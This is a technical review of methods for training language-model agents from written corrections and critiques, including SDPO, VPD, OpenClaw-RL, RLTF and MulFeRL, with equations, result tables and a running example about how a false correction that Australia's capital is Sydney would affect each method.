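Fine-tuning on rewrites requires a second attempt for every correction, and it teaches the agent to imitate every word of that attempt, including words unrelated to the correction. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) needs no second attempt, because it puts the correction in the prompt and has the same model re-score the first attempt token by token. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, January 2026) introduced the method and tested it on science questions, tool use, and programming, where a failed attempt produces an error message.

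### Re-scoring the first attempt

For the Australia question, SDPO would work like this:

1. The agent answers "Sydney" without seeing any correction.
2. The user replies, "No, Sydney is the largest city; the capital is Canberra."
3. The training program adds the reply to the prompt and runs the model over the first attempt again. The model writes nothing new. It only calculates how likely each token, and each alternative to it, would have been with the correction in the prompt.
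4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the correction towards the re-scored ones.

The student is the model without the correction, and the self-teacher is the same model with it. Let *p*<sub>t</sub>(*v*) be the student's probability for token *v* at position *t*, given the question and the earlier tokens of the answer, and let *q*<sub>t</sub>(*v*) be the self-teacher's. SDPO minimises the KL divergence between them, summed over all positions in the answer:

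loss = Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>v</sub> *p*<sub>t</sub>(*v*) log( *p*<sub>t</sub>(*v*) / *q*<sub>t</sub>(*v*) )

During each update, the program treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise training could also reduce the loss by making the self-teacher ignore the correction.

Minimising this loss amounts to a policy-gradient update in which every possible token has its own advantage:

*A*<sub>t</sub>(*v*) = log( *q*<sub>t</sub>(*v*) / *p*<sub>t</sub>(*v*) )

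A token's advantage is positive if the correction makes the token more likely, negative if it makes it less likely, and zero if its probability doesn't change. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, then adds, "Don't include n." The self-teacher gives negative advantages to the tokens that set the end of the range and advantages near zero to most other tokens, although the user never said where the mistake was.

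### A true correction and a false one

The table below uses invented probabilities and treats each city's name as one token. In the first case, the agent gives Sydney the highest probability and the user corrects it. In the second, the agent gives Canberra a fairly high probability and the user wrongly replies, "No, it's Sydney."

| Reply | Token | Student | Self-teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
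| True correction | Sydney | 0.70 | 0.05 | −2.64 |
| | Canberra | 0.25 | 0.93 | +1.31 |
| | Anything else | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.92 |
| False correction | Canberra | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.81 |
| | Sydney | 0.08 | 0.58 | +1.98 |
| | Anything else | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

The true correction lowers the probability of Sydney and raises that of Canberra, and the false correction does the reverse. The loss is 1.56 for the true correction and 0.57 for the false one, and training reduces both in the same way. The loss is calculated only from the two sets of probabilities, so it doesn't depend on whether the correction was true.

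The model's resistance to false claims offers some protection. If the self-teacher still gave Canberra 0.90 after reading the false correction, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from it. But a model that resists all corrections would also leave Sydney at 0.70 after the true correction. Shapira and colleagues found that current models differ widely in how readily they adopt a user's claim.

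The wording of the self-teacher's prompt may weaken that resistance. Hübotter and colleagues introduce the feedback as coming from an "unsuccessful earlier attempt" and then tell the model to solve the question correctly. This is reasonable for programming tasks, because failed tests have already shown the attempt was wrong. With an unchecked reply from a user, the same wording would imply that Canberra was wrong before the model read the user's claim.

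The number of tokens the program compares at each position also matters. Hübotter and colleagues use the student's 100 most likely tokens and group the rest together. Using only one sampled token takes less computation. If that token is Sydney, the update, like a bare verdict, lowers Sydney's probability without singling out Canberra. Over many samples the one-token version gives the same update on average, but it directly raises Canberra's probability only when the student happens to produce Canberra. That could take a long time if the student almost never gets the fact right.

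### Why the teacher should change slowly

The student and the self-teacher share their weights, so every update to the student also changes the self-teacher, which can make training unstable. When Hübotter and colleagues let the self-teacher change with every update, the best accuracy on programming problems in the first 90 steps was 36.1%, and training eventually diverged. When they froze the self-teacher at the model's initial weights, the best accuracy over the same steps was 48.8%.

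A compromise is to update the self-teacher slowly with an exponential moving average. After each step, the program replaces 1% of the self-teacher's weights with the student's, in the sense that

new teacher = 0.99 × old teacher + 0.01 × student

After 90 steps, the initial weights still make up about 40% of the average. This version reached 49.3%, and another that blended the current self-teacher with the initial one reached 50.6%. There is therefore a strong case for slowing the teacher down, but updating it at all gained only 0.5 to 1.8 points over the frozen version.

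*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. A frozen teacher did better than one that moved by 5% per step. The proposed explanation is a feedback loop. The student learns to write shorter and more confident answers, then becomes the next teacher and reinforces even more confident ones. At 5% per step, the initial weights make up only about 1% of the average after 90 steps, so this teacher was much less tied to its initial weights than the one above. The best update speed for the teacher probably depends on the model and the task.

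### Results on programs and science questions

The main programming test used Qwen3-8B and 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6. When a program failed, the feedback was a working program from another attempt at the same problem or, if there was none, the error message or failed tests. SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while an improved version of GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated programs.

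Training and evaluation used the same problems, but training used half of each problem's unit tests and evaluation used all of them. The result therefore shows that the model learned to solve problems on which it had received feedback. This is similar to asking the agent about the capital of Australia again after correcting it. The result is weaker evidence that a correction about Australia would improve the agent's answers about Turkey.

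Error messages also account for only part of the gain. After 60 steps, the score was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with only the model's own working programs, and 48.3% with both. A working program is more like a reply that contains "Canberra", while a failed test may show only that "Sydney" is wrong. Adding the student's failed program to the self-teacher's prompt lowered the score to 44.5%, because the self-teacher then tended to repeat it.

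Hübotter and colleagues also tried the approach from the previous section, fine-tuning on successful answers that the self-teacher had written. It reached 42.7%, slightly above GRPO and well below SDPO, and used twice as many generated programs per step. The average score on other tests fell from 43.5 to 41.4, slightly more than with SDPO, where it fell to 42.4.

SDPO depends on how well a model can use feedback in its prompt. Its advantage over GRPO was large for the bigger Qwen3 models and slight for the smaller ones. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older and weaker model, SDPO did worse than GRPO.

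The science questions are closer to question answering, but they involved no written corrections. The feedback on a wrong answer was a successful attempt at the same question. If the model answered Sydney in six of eight attempts and Canberra in two, SDPO would show the self-teacher one of the Canberra answers while it re-scored the Sydney ones. If all eight answers were Sydney, SDPO would have no correct answer to show. The table gives the best accuracy on new questions within five hours of training.

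| Subject | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5% | 80.9% | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 72.7% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| Biology | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Materials | 77.1% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 79.1% |

In biology, SDPO was far ahead of this version of GRPO after one hour (50.6% against 35.1% for Qwen3-8B), but GRPO overtook it later. GRPO's later lead doesn't look like a fluke, because Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with both models in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, and GRPO again finished slightly ahead in biology.

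In their repeat of the programming test, SDPO reached 47.3%, close to the original figure, but GRPO reached 45.6%, so SDPO's lead shrank from 7.6 points to 1.7. SDPO's advantage seems to depend heavily on how well GRPO is set up.

### Learning from a user's next message

In March, *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applied SDPO to ordinary conversations. The user's next message, whatever it was, went into the self-teacher's prompt with an instruction to use it as a guide. No separate program decides whether the message is a correction. In theory, none is needed, because re-scoring the answer after an unrelated message should leave its probabilities unchanged.

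Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrated this with a small set of exchanges. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words like "Hey" and "Just" got large negative advantages. When the user instead asked for 27 × 4, the advantages were near zero throughout. Unrelated messages sometimes produced small positive advantages, as if the user had mildly approved of the answer by moving on. An agent that has correctly answered "Canberra" might therefore not be penalized if the user next asks about the largest city, but that question is much closer to the original topic than a multiplication problem is to an email.

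The training data came from WildFeedback, a collection of real conversations selected for signs of feedback. About 14,000 of these conversations contained a follow-up message, which gave around 50,000 answers with replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers, so the models being trained re-scored text they hadn't written. As in Jin and colleagues' experiments, some complaints may not have applied to the models being trained.

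Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures. Its score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, and from 62.5% to 63.3% on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval (37.9% to 46.1%), but its score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0% to 7.8%, and its MMLU-Pro score barely changed. Two versions of Olmo3-7B improved slightly.

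Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on the logged answers cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9%, so SDPO's gains didn't come from imitating them.

WildFeedback keeps only about 3% of the conversations in a larger collection, WildChat. When trained on a random sample of WildChat of the same size, Qwen3-8B still improved to 50.7% on AlpacaEval and 84.5% on IFEval, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 62.5% to 62.4%. Training on unfiltered messages did little harm in this test, though the model improved less than it did with WildFeedback. None of the tests checked whether the model now gave the right answer to a factual question on which a user had corrected it.

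The method adapts quickly to individual preferences. A simulated user who liked short, casual summaries preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. In another test, the simulated user's preferences switched to their opposites after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted. This flexibility is useful when a user changes their mind about style, but it is a risk for facts. A run of users who insist that the answer is Sydney could push the model towards it just as easily.

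Kleine Buening and colleagues give a theoretical reason why the method should work. Under idealised assumptions, it makes the model better at satisfying the user who wrote the reply. But a user who believes that Sydney is Australia's capital will be more satisfied with the answer "Sydney". They acknowledge that SDPO by itself can't distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones, so a checker still has to do that.

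### Turning replies into hints

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains agents while people use them and adds a step between the user's reply and the self-teacher. A judge model reads each reply and votes on whether the previous answer was good, bad or neutral. If the judge finds a useful correction in the reply, it condenses the correction into a short hint, such as "The capital is Canberra, not the largest city", which is added to the self-teacher's prompt. A reply such as "Thanks, looks good" leads to a positive vote but no hint.

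When there are several candidate hints, the system picks the one that changes the model's likely next tokens least. It lists the student's four most likely tokens at each position and the self-teacher's four under each hint, then chooses the hint for which the self-teacher's tokens overlap most with the student's. This avoids targets too far from what the student would write, which can destabilise training. In a test with a larger model, learning users' preferences took an average of 12.5 sessions with this rule and 16.1 with randomly chosen hints. However, the rule does not check whether a hint is true.

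Training then adjusts only the student's four most likely tokens. For the Australia question, Canberra would almost certainly be among them. For an obscure fact, the right answer might not be among those four, and the hint could then lower the probability of wrong answers without directly raising the probability of the right one.

In its tests with personal agents, OpenClaw-RL also limits each token's difference in log probability to between −1 and +1, then multiplies it by the student's probability for that token. In the example above, the true correction would push against Sydney with a strength of about 0.70 × −1 = −0.70, and the false correction would push against Canberra with 0.90 × −0.81 = −0.73. The limit keeps any one correction from causing an extreme update, but here the false correction still pushes at least as hard as the true one.

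The main experiment used three simulated users with fixed preferences. A student wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. Their tasks came from a set of school mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took for Qwen3-4B's first reply to meet a user's preference three times in a row, before the user had stated it. They repeated each experiment five times.

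| Method | Sessions, one model for all three users | Sessions, a separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Votes only (GRPO) | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints and votes | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, a memory system | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Hints alone were by far the slowest method, although they contain more information than votes. Wang and colleagues point out that every scored reply provides a vote but only some provide a hint. Combining hints and votes was faster than either memory system when all three users shared a model. The difference disappeared when each user had a separate model.

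An earlier version of the experiment suggests that hints alone work, but slowly. According to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*, the student's score for how well the agent matched their tastes started at 0.17. After eight training steps, it was 0.25 with either signal alone and 0.76 with both. By step 16, the score with hints alone had reached 0.72.

The agent in these experiments learned to drop bold text or add "well done!", changes that a program can check by looking for certain words and formatting. The experiments give no evidence about whether it can learn facts, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

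### When the feedback adds little

Training on feedback doesn't always do better than training without it. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, Barnes (2026) tested SDPO with a 120-billion-parameter model on five tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics chips. When the self-teacher's prompt included feedback about errors and speed, 26.3% of the programs were both correct and faster than the reference, compared with 30.4% without that feedback.

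The version without feedback won all three runs, but results varied by about eight points from run to run, and one version would win all three a quarter of the time even if the two were equally good. Barnes suggests that feedback was redundant because each program already received a precise speed score. The setting was also poor for training in general. Each run used only 320 programs, and drawing more samples from the untrained model worked better than a few steps of reward-based training. The result is a reason to include a no-feedback version in any test of SDPO, but it is weak evidence about whether feedback helps when a user supplies a missing fact.

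An October study of agents that act in simulated environments is harder to dismiss. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to handle shop customers' requests on a test called τ-bench. The feedback was whatever the environment returned after each action, such as a tool's output. The table shows success rates when the models had four tries at each task.

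| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 35.7% |
| SDPO with the environment's responses | 30.4% | 36.8% |
| SDPO with the right outcome and success labels added | 22.5% | 30.6% |
| GRPO with rewards | 33.3% | 39.1% |
| SELF, the paper's own method | 38.7% | 43.2% |

Putting the responses in the self-teacher's prompt improved results by 3.2 points for one model and 1.1 for the other. But adding more information made SDPO perform worse than no training. This may be because a self-teacher given the right outcome favours actions that the student has no basis for choosing without it.

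SELF keeps the self-teacher but also trains the model to predict the feedback. For a question-answering agent, this would mean learning that the answer "Sydney" is likely to get the reply "No, the capital is Canberra." Without the prediction task, the self-teacher succeeded 30.1% of the time and the student 29.4%, so the student had almost nothing to learn from the self-teacher. With the prediction task, the figures rose to 46.7% and 38.7%.

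SDPO also damaged the smaller model's general knowledge in this study, lowering its MMLU-Pro score from 34.4% to 31.0%. SELF left the score almost unchanged at 34.5%. Kleine Buening and colleagues saw no damage from SDPO, but they trained on varied conversations rather than one narrow kind of task.

A strong self-teacher doesn't guarantee a strong student either. SELF's best self-teacher scored 49.1%, but the student it produced scored only 36.5%. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) describes a more serious case with agents that search for information while they answer, the closest of these experiments to factual question answering. The self-teacher was often better than the student, but the student improved only briefly and then got worse. It had started writing similar reasoning and search steps regardless of the question.

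*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that a step towards a teacher with a higher expected reward can lower the student's expected reward, even with only three possible answers. Suppose the right answer is Canberra, but the student gives Canberra 5%, Sydney 55% and Melbourne 40%, and a user replies only that Melbourne is wrong. The self-teacher might then give Canberra 6%, Sydney 90% and Melbourne 4%. It is slightly better than the student, but nearly all the probability taken from Melbourne has gone to Sydney. In a simple model with one adjustable score per answer, a single step of size 1 towards this teacher raises Sydney's probability so much that Canberra's falls to about 4%. A reply that names Canberra avoids this problem because the self-teacher then moves mostly towards the right answer.

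### Training the teacher as well

SDPO never trains the self-teacher to interpret feedback, so it relies on whatever ability the model already has. Li and colleagues argue that this limits how much the student can learn, since the self-teacher's advantage shrinks as the student learns the easy corrections. Their method, Variational Policy Distillation (VPD), published in May, alternates between training the teacher and training the student. The teacher and student still use the same weights and differ only in their prompts.

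To train the teacher, the program needs to know which attempts succeeded. It gives each attempt *y* a score based on how much the feedback changes its probability:

*s*(*y*) = β log( *q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*) )

Here *q*(*y*) and *p*(*y*) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the whole answer, and β is a constant. Training raises the scores of successful attempts by minimising −log σ(*s* − δ) and lowers the scores of failed ones by minimising −log σ(δ − *s*). The function σ is the same as in DPO, and δ is the midpoint between the two groups' average scores. The student's probabilities stay fixed during this stage, which helps keep the teacher close to what the student can currently write.

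The second stage is ordinary SDPO with the improved teacher. Li and colleagues updated the teacher after every five student updates. With this schedule, the smallest model averaged 74.3% on the science questions, compared with 70.2% when they updated the teacher after every student update and 69.3% when they updated it after every ten.

Teacher training could make the self-teacher better at resisting false corrections. In the example above, the reply "No, it's Sydney" lowered the probability of the right answer, Canberra, from 0.90 to 0.40, which gives Canberra a score of −0.81 with β = 1. If a checker has independently confirmed Canberra, teacher training would push that score back up, and the teacher would learn to give the false reply less weight. If the checker accepted what the user said, teacher training would push the score down further. Li and colleagues didn't test false corrections,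 and they list the effect of noisy feedback as future work.

On LiveCodeBench, VPD reached 49.6%, 2.3 points more than SDPO in the same study. On the science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 77.2% with VPD, 74.4% with SDPO and 73.1% with GRPO. As in Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, the feedback was a successful attempt at the same question.

Li and colleagues then replaced the successful attempts with critiques that the model itself wrote when an attempt failed. VPD averaged 78.1% and SDPO 74.9%, about the same as before. This setup tests written feedback more directly on questions with known answers, and it works even when every attempt in a group is wrong. But the critiques still can't supply a fact that the model lacks.

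Training the teacher increased the running time by 30 to 55%. It also failed to fix two weaknesses of self-distillation. On mathematics, accuracy under SDPO collapsed during training, and VPD only delayed the collapse, while accuracy under GRPO kept rising and reached 83.8% on a standard test. The same thing happened when Li and colleagues started from a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They suspect such a model can't interpret the feedback in its prompt, so the self-teacher gives the student poor targets from the start.

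## Combining corrections with a reward

SDPO moves an agent towards whatever answer a correction favours, so the agent can learn from a false correction as readily as from a true one. For example, a false correction could teach it that Australia's capital is Sydney. One possible safeguard is to score the corrected answer separately and use the score to decide whether the agent learns from it. Researchers were already combining written corrections with rewards for question answering in 2016.

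### A teacher who rewards and comments

In 2016, Li and colleagues built a film-trivia bot, a small neural network that chose its answer from a list of candidates. A teacher asked a question, the bot answered, and the teacher replied. In the main simulated version, the teacher rewarded only half of the right answers and replied to every wrong answer with a comment containing the right one. An answer that earned no reward could therefore be either right or wrong.

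The researchers compared three ways of learning. Reward-based imitation trains the bot to repeat the answers that earned a reward and ignores the others. When the bot learned continuously, it also had to guess at random sometimes, because a bot that always gives the answer it ranks highest may never find the right one to imitate. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, so it also learns from answers that earned no reward. Reward-based imitation and REINFORCE performed about equally well once the researchers had tuned the amount of guessing.

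The third way, forward prediction, needs no reward. The bot learns to predict the teacher's comment from the question and the answer it gave. Suppose the bot was asked for the capital of Australia and answered Sydney, and the teacher replied, "No, the answer is Canberra." To predict this comment, the network blends all the candidate answers, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, and adds a mark for the answer it gave, which is stronger the more probable that answer is. If Canberra dominates the blend and the mark on Sydney is weak, both "No" and "Canberra" are easier to predict. Learning to predict comments can therefore also improve the bot's ranking of answers.

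Forward prediction was unstable. In one test, the bot answered questions about short stories, such as "Where is Mary?" The researchers trained it fully on one batch of exchanges, used it to collect the next batch, and did this six times. The accuracy of reward-based imitation rose steadily from 74% to 98%, while forward prediction scored 99%, 96%, 100%, 30%, 100% and 29%. Once the bot was nearly always right, it received too few negative comments and learned to predict the same comment regardless of the answer. Its mistakes then drew enough negative comments for it to recover in the next round. Balancing the positive and negative comments kept accuracy at 97% or above, and combining forward prediction with imitation kept it at 94% or above. A deployed agent that is usually right would produce the same imbalance.

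Li and colleagues then paid people to write the film questions and the comments. The researchers first trained the bot on 1,000 questions with known answers. The bot then answered 10,000 more, and the workers commented on its answers. The researchers also knew the answers to these questions, so they could decide how many of the right answers to reward.

| Training | No rewards | All right answers rewarded |
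|---|---|---|
| Reward-based imitation | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| Forward prediction | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| Both | 43.1% | 44.1% |

Adding comments to imitation raised accuracy by 9.8 points, while adding rewards raised it by 4.2. Training with 1,000 known answers and 10,000 comments gave slightly higher accuracy than ordinary training on 5,000 known answers, which reached 42.9%.

The content of the comments made a large difference. With comments written by a program, the combined method reached 40.8% when they said only "right" or "wrong" and 49.4% when they gave the right answer. It reached 44.1% with human comments, which mixed verdicts, hints and answers. The workers who wrote these saw the correct answers as they wrote, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of false corrections.

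### Moving success from the second attempt to the first

Reinforcement Learning from Text Feedback (RLTF; Song et al., February 2026) applies both imitation and comment prediction to a modern language model. A larger model writes a critique of the agent's first attempt, the agent tries again, and each attempt receives a reward.

Rewarding second attempts as well as first ones can teach a model to use critiques without improving its first attempts. On Knights and Knaves, a set of puzzles about who is lying, a model trained with GRPO on both attempts solved 63.6% after a critique but 35.2% without one. A model trained on first attempts alone, with no critiques, solved 37.3%. But on Binary Matrix, a puzzle about distances in a grid, rewarding both attempts raised first-attempt accuracy to 95.0%, compared with 12.5% for training on first attempts alone.

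RLTF's first method is a form of self-distillation that uses the second attempt to train the first. Let *x* be the question and *x*′ the question together with the first attempt and the correction. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward of an answer *y* given to *x* alone. The agent draws its second attempts from *p*(*y* | *x*′), however, so the calculation has to reweight them:

expected reward = Σ<sub>y</sub> *p*(*y* | *x*′) × *w*(*y*) × *r*(*y*), where *w*(*y*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*y* | *x*′)

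If the agent says Canberra 10% of the time without the correction and 90% of the time with it, the weight for Canberra is 0.10/0.90 = 0.11. The sum is then 0.90 × 0.11 × 1 = 0.10, which is the first-attempt accuracy, as it should be. Taking the gradient and subtracting a baseline *b* gives the update for each second attempt:

*w*(*y*) × (*r* − *b*) × ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*)

This is correct on average but works badly. A right answer that the agent would rarely give unaided counts for very little. If the probability of Canberra without the correction were 0.1%, its weight would be about 0.001. The weights also vary enormously for long answers, because the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the log probabilities of an answer with and without the critique differed by 142 on average, which is a ratio of more than 10<sup>61</sup>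 to 1. Training remained unstable even when Song and colleagues capped the weights, so they dropped them:

(*r* − *b*) × ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*)

The simpler update no longer follows first-attempt accuracy exactly, but it gave better results. It counts each correct second attempt in full, however unlikely that attempt was without the correction. The prompt for the second attempt also told the model to write a fresh solution that didn't mention the correction, which kept replies like "You're right, I'm sorry, it's Canberra" out of the training data.

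Unlike ILF, which only trains the model to imitate selected rewrites, this update can also make a wrong second attempt less likely, depending on the baseline.

### Why the baseline comes from first attempts

GRPO would normally use the mean reward of the second attempts as their baseline. But good corrections make nearly all second attempts right. If each of eight second attempts has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all eight are right is 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or about 66%. When all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them, although its first attempts may still be poor. This happens more often as the corrections improve.

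Song and colleagues subtract the mean reward of the first attempts instead. If two of eight first attempts give the correct answer, Canberra, the baseline is 0.25. A second attempt that gives Canberra has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, even if all eight second attempts are right. A second attempt that gives Melbourne because the correction was false has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so training makes Melbourne less likely. The table shows how these advantages change with the quality of the first attempts.

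| First attempts right | Advantage of a right second attempt | Advantage of a wrong second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 of 8 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.125 | −0.875 |

The protection is therefore strongest for facts the agent already mostly gets right. An agent that never says Canberra doesn't learn to say Melbourne from a false correction, but it doesn't learn to avoid Melbourne either.

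The experiments were not a hard test of this protection. An exchange normally ended if the first attempt was right, so a misleading critique could only follow a wrong one. The critic had no chance to talk the model out of a right answer, as a user might by replying "No, it's Sydney" when the model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital.

On Knights and Knaves and on mathematics, the first-attempt baseline did clearly better than the second-attempt baseline. Both did better than imitating only the correct second attempts.

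### Predicting the correction

RLTF's second method revives forward prediction. After the agent answers "Sydney" and receives a correction *c*, training minimises −log *p*(*c* | question, "Sydney"), using a prompt to criticise an answer. Song and colleagues add this loss, with a weight of 0.2, to ordinary reward training on both attempts.

The main benefit is that the agent can also learn from failed attempts. With rewards alone, an agent that succeeds with probability ε needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to estimate whether a change to its weights would help. The untrained model solved 0.1% of the Binary Matrix puzzles, so it would need about 1,000 attempts, nearly all of them failures. Each failure still comes with a critique that the model can learn to predict. In a simplified mathematical model, Song and colleagues show that predicting critiques can change parts of the agent's internal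 representation that rewards barely affect. They don't prove that this raises accuracy.

The prediction loss doesn't use the reward, so it has no protection against false corrections. If the agent answers "Canberra" and a user replies "No, it's Sydney", the agent learns to predict that reply. It can do this without believing the reply, and the reward still favours "Canberra" when the agent answers. But both tasks change the same weights, and the study didn't measure whether learning to predict false corrections makes the answers worse.

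An agent that can predict corrections can also write them when no corrector is present. It answers, criticises its answer and revises, for as many rounds as the developer allows. Song and colleagues tried up to five rounds on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On MATH500, rewarding the model for self-criticism that led to a right revision did not alone make the rounds more useful. Adding the prediction loss clearly helped, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

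For the Australia question, an agent that had learned to expect "No, the capital is Canberra" after answering "Sydney" might catch its own mistake this way.

### Results on puzzles and mathematics

Qwen3-235B, which wrote the critiques, was nearly thirty times the size of Llama-3.1-8B, the model being trained. Its prompt contained the problem and Llama's solution but no reference answer, so it had to find the errors itself and could be wrong. The reward for puzzles and mathematics came from a separate check of the final answer.

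The critic could often work out the answer, though, and nothing stopped it from including the answer in its critique. In one published example, the critique lists every square on the path the learner was supposed to find. In another, it corrects the learner's addition and states the total, 56,841, which is the answer to the problem. These critiques give the answer, as "the capital is Canberra" does, while "that's the largest city, not the capital" only explains the mistake.

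The table shows first-attempt accuracy without any critique. DAPO and DeepMath are two collections of mathematics problems used for training.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO, first attempts only | GRPO, both attempts | RLTF, self-distillation | RLTF, predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
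| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

Both methods more than doubled GRPO's score on Knights and Knaves and on Shortest Path. On MATH500 after training on DAPO, they gained only 2.2 and 4.1 points. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test resembles the training material. The 200 test puzzles of each kind were new, but they came from the same program as the training puzzles, so one procedure solves all puzzles of that kind. No such procedure answers questions about capitals, so gains as large seem unlikely there.

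On Shortest Path, the model trained with GRPO alone got stuck answering "infeasible" to every grid. A critique that pointed out a valid move could get the learner to stop doing this, which explains some of the gain.

Part of the gain may also come from the critic's greater ability. The comparison didn't include a version of Llama trained on the larger model's own solutions, so the results don't separate the effect of the critiques from the effect of learning from a stronger model.

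To see whether the wording of the critiques mattered, the researchers replaced each one with a single sentence saying whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation did worse with these sentences than with full critiques on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. For GRPO trained on both attempts, the replacement made little difference to first-attempt performance on Knights and Knaves.

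### Asking for feedback only after failure

RLTF requests a critique for every failed attempt, even when other attempts at the same question have succeeded. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, use feedback only when all eight attempts at a question fail, which is when GRPO has nothing to learn from. Their method works like this:

1. If some of the eight attempts are right, training proceeds with GRPO and nobody writes feedback. If all eight are right, the program skips the question.
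2. If all eight are wrong, GPT-4o receives the question, the attempts and their rewards. It summarises what went wrong and suggests how to fix it.
3. The agent makes eight new attempts with this feedback in its prompt. If all of them fail again, it gets one more round.
4. If some of the new attempts succeed, GRPO trains on the new group. If all of them succeed, the program pairs each with one of the earlier failures and trains on the pairs with a loss similar to DPO's.
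5. If the last round also fails, the question changes nothing.

Suppose the agent answers Sydney in all eight first attempts, and the feedback wrongly gives Melbourne as the answer. The agent then answers Melbourne in the new attempts, the scoring program rejects all eight, and the agent's weights do not change. If the agent had answered Canberra in one of the first attempts, it would not have received the feedback.

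MulFeRL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning to 46.3%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO, and Qwen3-4B's to 68.4%, compared with 61.2%. The models received no feedback during these tests. In the same comparison, RLTF's prediction method scored 39.1% and 62.8%, slightly worse than GRPO with the first model and slightly better with the second. Song and colleagues reported a larger benefit, but researchers testing a competing method may not tune it as carefully as their own.

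The extra attempts may explain part of MulFeRL's advantage. MulFeRL allowed up to 24 attempts per question instead of eight. When Li and colleagues removed the feedback to measure its contribution, they also removed the extra attempts. Removing both lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 from 78.7% to 70.8%.

MulFeRL also trains on the new attempts with the feedback still in the prompt, a practice RLTF was designed to avoid. The agent still got better at answering mathematics problems without feedback, perhaps because the feedback used in training described an approach and left the agent to carry it out. If a correction gives the answer itself, such as "Canberra", the agent might mostly learn to copy it.

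In the experiment most relevant to false corrections, Li and colleagues varied feedback quality by training Qwen3-4B with feedback from four models of different strength. The table shows the average score over the same eight tests. GRPO, which uses no feedback, scored 61.2%.

| Feedback written by | SDPO | RLTF, predicting critiques | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model | 57.9% | 58.4% | 61.3% |
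| An untrained copy of the agent | 60.1% | 59.7% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 62.4% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 62.8% | 68.4% |

With feedback from the smallest model, SDPO and RLTF did about three points worse than training without feedback, while MulFeRL did no worse. This fits the idea that bad feedback does harm unless a right answer has to confirm it. RLTF also uses rewards, but its prediction loss trains the model on every critique, good or bad. These results may not carry over to a user with a misconception about Australia, who would insist on one false answer, whereas a weak critic mostly gives vague or mistaken advice about mathematics.

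### Where the score comes from

A reward protects against a false correction only if it doesn't depend on that correction. Suppose an agent is asked for the capital of Australia. It answers Canberra in seven of eight first attempts and Sydney in the other, and a user insists that Sydney is right. If the score comes from an answer key, the baseline (the mean score of the first attempts) is 0.875, and a second attempt that answers Sydney gets 0 − 0.875 = −0.875. If the score comes from the user's claim, the baseline is 0.125 and the same attempt gets 1 − 0.125 = +0.875. The update is equally strong in both cases, but the second trains the agent to give the wrong answer.

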